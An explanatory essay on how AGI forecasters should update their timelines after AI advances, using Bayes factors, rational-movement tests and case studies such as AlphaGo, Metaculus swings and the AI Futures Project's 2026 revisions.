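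| Chance of the advance in the four cases | Overall chance | Median if it happens | Median if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 94% | Early 2038 | Spring 2047 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 56% | Start of 2036 | Late 2043 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 10% | Mid-2033 | Early 2039 |

If the nearly certain advance succeeds, the estimated date moves about four months earlier, but if it fails, the date moves almost nine years later. The unlikely advance would shift the date much more by succeeding than by failing.

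In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, applied this argument to fear of AI rather than to forecast dates. Many people became much more worried when they tried GPT-4. He argued that if they could already tell the next model would be better, they should have been worried in advance. He admits to the same mistake. When a friend told him that people would soon put intelligent agents into simulated worlds, he agreed. But when he saw a paper months later about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation.

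Some people have good reason to react to news that others expected. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) pointed out that before the public could try GPT-4, outsiders heard the same breathless claims about it as about IBM's Watson, which had disappointed them. They could tell the difference only by using the system. A researcher who had tested early versions had less to learn from the release.

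The absence of an advance is harder to notice, because companies don't announce what they haven't invented. One remedy is to write down predictions beforehand, along with how to change the estimate if they fail. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post, does this for a year of AI progress.

Time passing without AGI is also evidence. If 2030 ends without AGI, the invented forecaster has to remove the 20% probability given to the first period and share it among the other periods in proportion to their existing probabilities. The median then moves from mid-2038 to the end of 2040, even without any bad news about the technology. A forecaster who keeps the same median date for several years has therefore responded to some good news in that time.

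### How much a rational forecaster moves

Forecasters who often change their estimates may be responding to evidence or only to the prevailing mood. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much movement to expect from someone who follows Bayes' rule. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

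If movement is measured by squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When *p* changes by *d*, uncertainty falls by *d*² − (1 − 2*p*)*d*. A rational forecaster expects *d* to average zero, so the second term also averages zero, and the expected fall is the average of *d*². Uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, so the expected total movement over a forecast's life is the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*).

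For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

The forecaster with a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 should expect a lifetime movement of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). Learning whether the job-learning system exists by the end of 2027 accounts for about 0.009 of that expected movement, or roughly 6%, so even an important advance leaves most of the question open.

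Suppose the forecaster jumps to 50% after a product launch and returns to 20% a few months later. The two moves add 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, which is more than the expected lifetime total of 0.16, and the forecaster is still as uncertain as at the start. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, since 0.16 is an average. A rational forecaster at 20% can have up to a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would push the average of their later estimates above 20%. By similar reasoning, the chance of then falling back to 20% can be as high as 62.5%. Up to a quarter of rational forecasters who start at 20% could therefore make this swing.

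Augenblick and Rabin also give a general limit for a single forecast. If it starts at 20%, movement has to exceed about 2.2 before a critic can reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational. That would take thirteen of these round trips. They consider such limits very conservative, and the test works better on many forecasts at once. When they applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to on others.

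The test doesn't work on dates because an expected year, unlike a probability, has no fixed limits. A forecaster who thinks both 2030 and 2150 are plausible can rationally move the expected year by decades. Many AGI forecasters publish little more than a median, so outsiders can't use the test to check whether they overreact. Also publishing the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year would make this possible.

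New data can make a forecast less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when the automated coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily rise. If progress disappoints, the forecast spreads over more distant years, which may make the forecasters less sure of the date.

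### Weak signals and strong ones

People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted to signals with Bayes factors below 1.5, treating the weakest as if they were twice as strong, and underreacted when the factor was 2 or more. The advance in the invented forecast has a Bayes factor of 1.6 for AGI by 2030, which is in the range where people were about right.

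Suppose ten small, independent pieces of AI news each have a factor of 1.1. Together they should raise a 20% chance to 39%. Someone who treats each as twice as strong as it really is will use 1.1² (1.21) every time and end up at 63%. The experiment doesn't establish that people would make the full error ten times in a row, and it also found that people give too little weight to the *number* of signals.

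The same pattern appeared where people had money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues found that estimates moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end, both in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in trading of options on American shares. AGI forecasts are mostly about distant events, and most AI news is weak evidence about them, so forecasters are more likely to overreact from week to week. But they may also react too little to the rare result that should change their estimates a lot.

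### When AGI needs several breakthroughs

The value of an advance also depends on what else is missing. Suppose AGI needs four independent breakthroughs, each of which takes ten years on average and is equally likely to come in any year until it does. If researchers pursue all four in parallel, the expected wait is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 20.8 years.

The first solution arrives after 2.5 years on average, because it can be to any of the four problems. The second takes another 3.3 years, the third another 5, and the last another 10, for a total of 20.8 years. If researchers solve one of the four today, the expected wait drops to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 18.3 years, a reduction of only 12%.

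If work on each breakthrough can't start until the previous one is made, the expected wait is 40 years, and making one breakthrough cuts it to 30. That is four times the reduction the same discovery would bring if researchers could work on all the breakthroughs at once.

| | Expected wait, four needed | Expected wait, three needed | Chance of AGI within 10 years, four needed | Chance of AGI within 10 years, three needed |
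|---|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel | 20.8 years | 18.3 years | 16% | 25% |
| In sequence | 40 years | 30 years | 2% | 8% |

These reductions apply to a breakthrough that arrives today. If the first of the parallel breakthroughs arrives on schedule, after 2.5 years, the expected date of AGI doesn't change, because 2.5 and 18.3 add up to the original 20.8 years. If five years pass without a breakthrough, the expected date moves five years later.

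The model is too simple in two ways. Researchers don't have a complete list of what is missing, so solving one problem can expose another. If the first breakthrough reveals the need for a fifth, four remain and the wait is back to 20.8 years. An advance can also speed up the rest of the work. If the first breakthrough unexpectedly doubles the pace of research on the other three, the wait falls from 20.8 years to 9.2. This is why AI that can do AI research should move an estimate more than an equally impressive AI that can compose music.

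In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Brendan Halstead thinks "epistemics and alignment" could be a bottleneck that delays the automated coder. If AI systems keep gaining technical skill but companies can't trust their judgement or motives any more than before, better coding scores will bring the milestone closer only up to a point. He notes that these problems have already held back the measured speed-up, so the current trend partly reflects them.

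### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Nobody can properly measure how far this moved AGI forecasts, because the first AI Impacts survey came after the match and Metaculus opened its AGI questions only in 2020.

AlphaGo's victory probably justified a small update towards early AGI. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as many times as needed, so a victory was plausible even if general intelligence was many decades away. AlphaGo also needed far more practice than a person. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues still thought it would be some years before AI could beat humans at Go after playing only as many games as the humans had. A Bayes factor of 1.2 would have raised a 20% chance of early AGI to 23%.

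### Metaculus from 2020 to 2023

The median forecast on Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question, which requires one system to pass four fairly modest tests, swung widely in the question's first three years.

| Date of reading | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 |
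| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |

The first and last readings come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the one for December 2022 from New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). The first reading means little, because only about 20 people had answered by then. The low point in August 2020 followed the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Over the next 14 months, the forecast date moved 15 years later. One reader wondered whether this was because nobody had announced GPT-4, which would at least mean that forecasters were treating the lack of news as evidence. But the passing of 14 months can't by itself justify a 15-year delay.

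In April 2022, the estimated time until artificial general intelligence dropped suddenly from about 20 years to about 10. The drop followed news of three models: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, whose developers showed that others had been using their computing power inefficiently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander doubted that these were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. He found it odd that they had halved the estimate when the past decade had seen four or five equally exciting developments.

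A rough calculation supports him. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and the median arrival date is 20 years away. The chance that it arrives within 10 years is then 29%. Raising that chance to 50%, which halves the median, takes a Bayes factor of 2.4. Five independent advances in a decade, each with that factor, would together raise the chance from 29% to 97%. So either most exciting advances should move the estimate much less, or these three together were unusually strong evidence.

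New forecasters may account for part of the drop. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the new median, the median would have moved to a date by which only about 38% of the original 284 had expected AGI, even if none of them changed their answers. Alexander suggested that a very gloomy post by Eliezer Yudkowsky may also have frightened people into earlier forecasts. The post had just appeared on a website that many forecasters read, and it contained little new about dates.

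The median for the harder Metaculus question, on the "first general" system, fell even further, from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, according to The Decoder. In late October 2026, three and a half years later, it was November 2030. If forecasters had simply been carried away by GPT-4, the median should have moved most of the way back toward 2057. Its stability suggests that the old date rested on assumptions few forecasters wanted to defend afterwards, though it doesn't show that the new date is right.

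A commenter under Leong's 2023 post fitted a line to the forecast dates for the first general AI system, which had been getting earlier, and found that the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the data since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023. Both days passed without AGI. The method was also wrong in principle, because forecasters who could see that their date would move 16 years earlier every year should have moved it at once.

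### The researchers' 13-year shift

Between two surveys, AI researchers moved their estimate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the same interval. 80,000 Hours takes the shift as a sign that the researchers were as surprised as everyone else.

The shift looks larger in years than in probabilities. The 2022 forecast reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the actual curve was probably a little higher, since such curves tend to rise fastest early. A Bayes factor of 2 raises 33% to 50%. It isn't excessive to conclude that ChatGPT and GPT-4 together were up to twice as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2047 as in one where it doesn't.

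Median dates far in the future exaggerate such changes because the probability rises slowly there. The invented forecast has four percentage points of probability in each year of the 2030s but only 1.25 in each year from 2041 to 2060. Ten extra points bring a median forward by two and a half years in the first period and by eight in the second. This also helps explain why Grace and colleagues found much smaller changes closer to the present. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved by only two years. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates in the second survey and 11 had later ones.

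Some of those smaller changes look too small. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it. They moved their estimate by two years when the evidence justified about four, which fits the finding that people underreact to strong signals.

### The AI Futures Project in April 2026

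On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters gave four main reasons:

- METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements;
- the data now included three more models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6;
- both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5;
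- Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three work-years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Only the last reason depends on an impression of a single model. Its effect can be estimated with the simple extrapolation from METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, though METR published that figure a month later. With a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time, the coder is 60 months away. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months brings the date forward by 16 months, and lowering the requirement brings it forward by another 6, so the measured trend accounts for almost three-quarters of the change. Lifland's date also moved by more than a year and a half, even though the project reports no such cut in his requirement.

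Kokotajlo may have counted Opus 4.6 twice. The trend already included its test results, so the impression it made should lower the requirement only if the model was more useful than its measured horizon implied. That is possible, since the forecasters reported that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", and Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

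They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They argued in a footnote that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do think so must count slightly in its favour. It can't count for much, because some enthusiasts would probably work at these companies even if it weren't possible.

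In the August update, Lifland raised the relevant estimate in his model from 2.1 to 2.3 after a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's ability to choose experiments was improving faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo left his estimate at 3 because it was already higher than the new evidence required.

Even several new models can leave a forecast almost unchanged. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked Kokotajlo why his chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23% despite the release of Anthropic's Fable. A 25% chance already implies some very impressive models in 2026. If those models arrive roughly on schedule while the deadline gets closer, a small fall is reasonable.

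In a Redwood Research post, the author raised their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a bit below 30%, mainly because of progress on large software tasks. That implies a Bayes factor of about 2.3 for all the new evidence together. The author called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could easily change them, so part of such a revision may come from thinking harder rather than from new evidence.

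### When a large update is right

A research advance most justifies a large update when it is strong evidence against the model behind a forecast. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in a model that gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, and 10% confidence in a rival that gives it 60%. The combined forecast is 15%. Then an advance occurs that the first model had given a 4% chance and the rival 50%. Confidence in the first model falls to 42%, and the combined forecast rises to 39%, although neither model's forecast has changed.

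The AI Futures Project was close to this position in November 2026, when METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic conflicted with its model and the forecasters kept the model. Someone with a serious rival model would have given that model more weight, and someone who doubted METR's estimate would have changed their forecast less.

This calculation works only if the rival view is specific enough to give the result a probability. A person who believes that language models only repeat their training data may not have asked what such systems should be unable to do, in which case no result counts against the belief. A forum post makes this point in its title, *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*. For example, "AGI is far away" implies no particular probability that a machine will prove a new theorem, but "AGI is far away because machines can't find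 new ideas" implies that such a proof is unlikely. Someone who held the second view should change their estimate a lot if a machine produces one.

### When a small update is right

Most advances don't refute anything. Two careful readers of the same announcement can rightly change their estimates by different amounts, depending on what they expected. If a new model lands on an existing trend line, a reader who already believed in the trend learns only that it has lasted a few more months, while one who expected it to break learns rather more.

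Other advances are too narrow to move an estimate much, as AlphaGo's victory probably was. An advance should count for more if its method also works on tasks with unclear goals and slow feedback.

A forecaster also has to allow for selective reporting. Companies announce their successes but seldom their failures, so in a month when dozens of laboratories are at work, forecasters are almost certain to hear of a remarkable result whether AGI is near or far. A result that a company chose from many attempts is weaker evidence than the same result on a test that outsiders had named beforehand.

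An unconfirmed result should move an estimate less than a confirmed one. In the invented forecast, suppose a company claims to have built the job-learning system and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the claim will hold up. The median moves from mid-2038 to about September 2037, which is ten months earlier, compared with two and a half years for a confirmed result. If the announcement leaves the chance at 56%, where it was before, the median should not move. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations should likewise count for less until mathematicians have checked it.

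### Questions to ask of a new result

- *How likely did it seem a month ago?* A written forecast is the best answer, because people who have seen a result tend to remember having expected it.
- *How much less likely would it be if AGI were thirty years away?* If the honest answer is "not much", the Bayes factor is close to 1.
- *Is it new evidence or the same evidence again?* A second advance as informative as the first would move the invented median from the start of 2036 to autumn 2033. A second benchmark score for the same model, measuring much the same skill, might not move it at all.
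- *Was this what was holding AGI back?* Solving one of several parallel problems saves little time unless it was the slowest or makes the others easier.
- *Has anyone outside the company repeated it, and did they choose the test?*
- *Which milestone does it bring closer?* Better coding bears directly on the automated coder, but it does little for a definition that requires a robot to assemble a model car.
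- *What did the same forecasters expect by now that hasn't happened?* Someone who moves a date earlier for every success and never later for a missing one will eventually predict AGI for next year, whatever the evidence.
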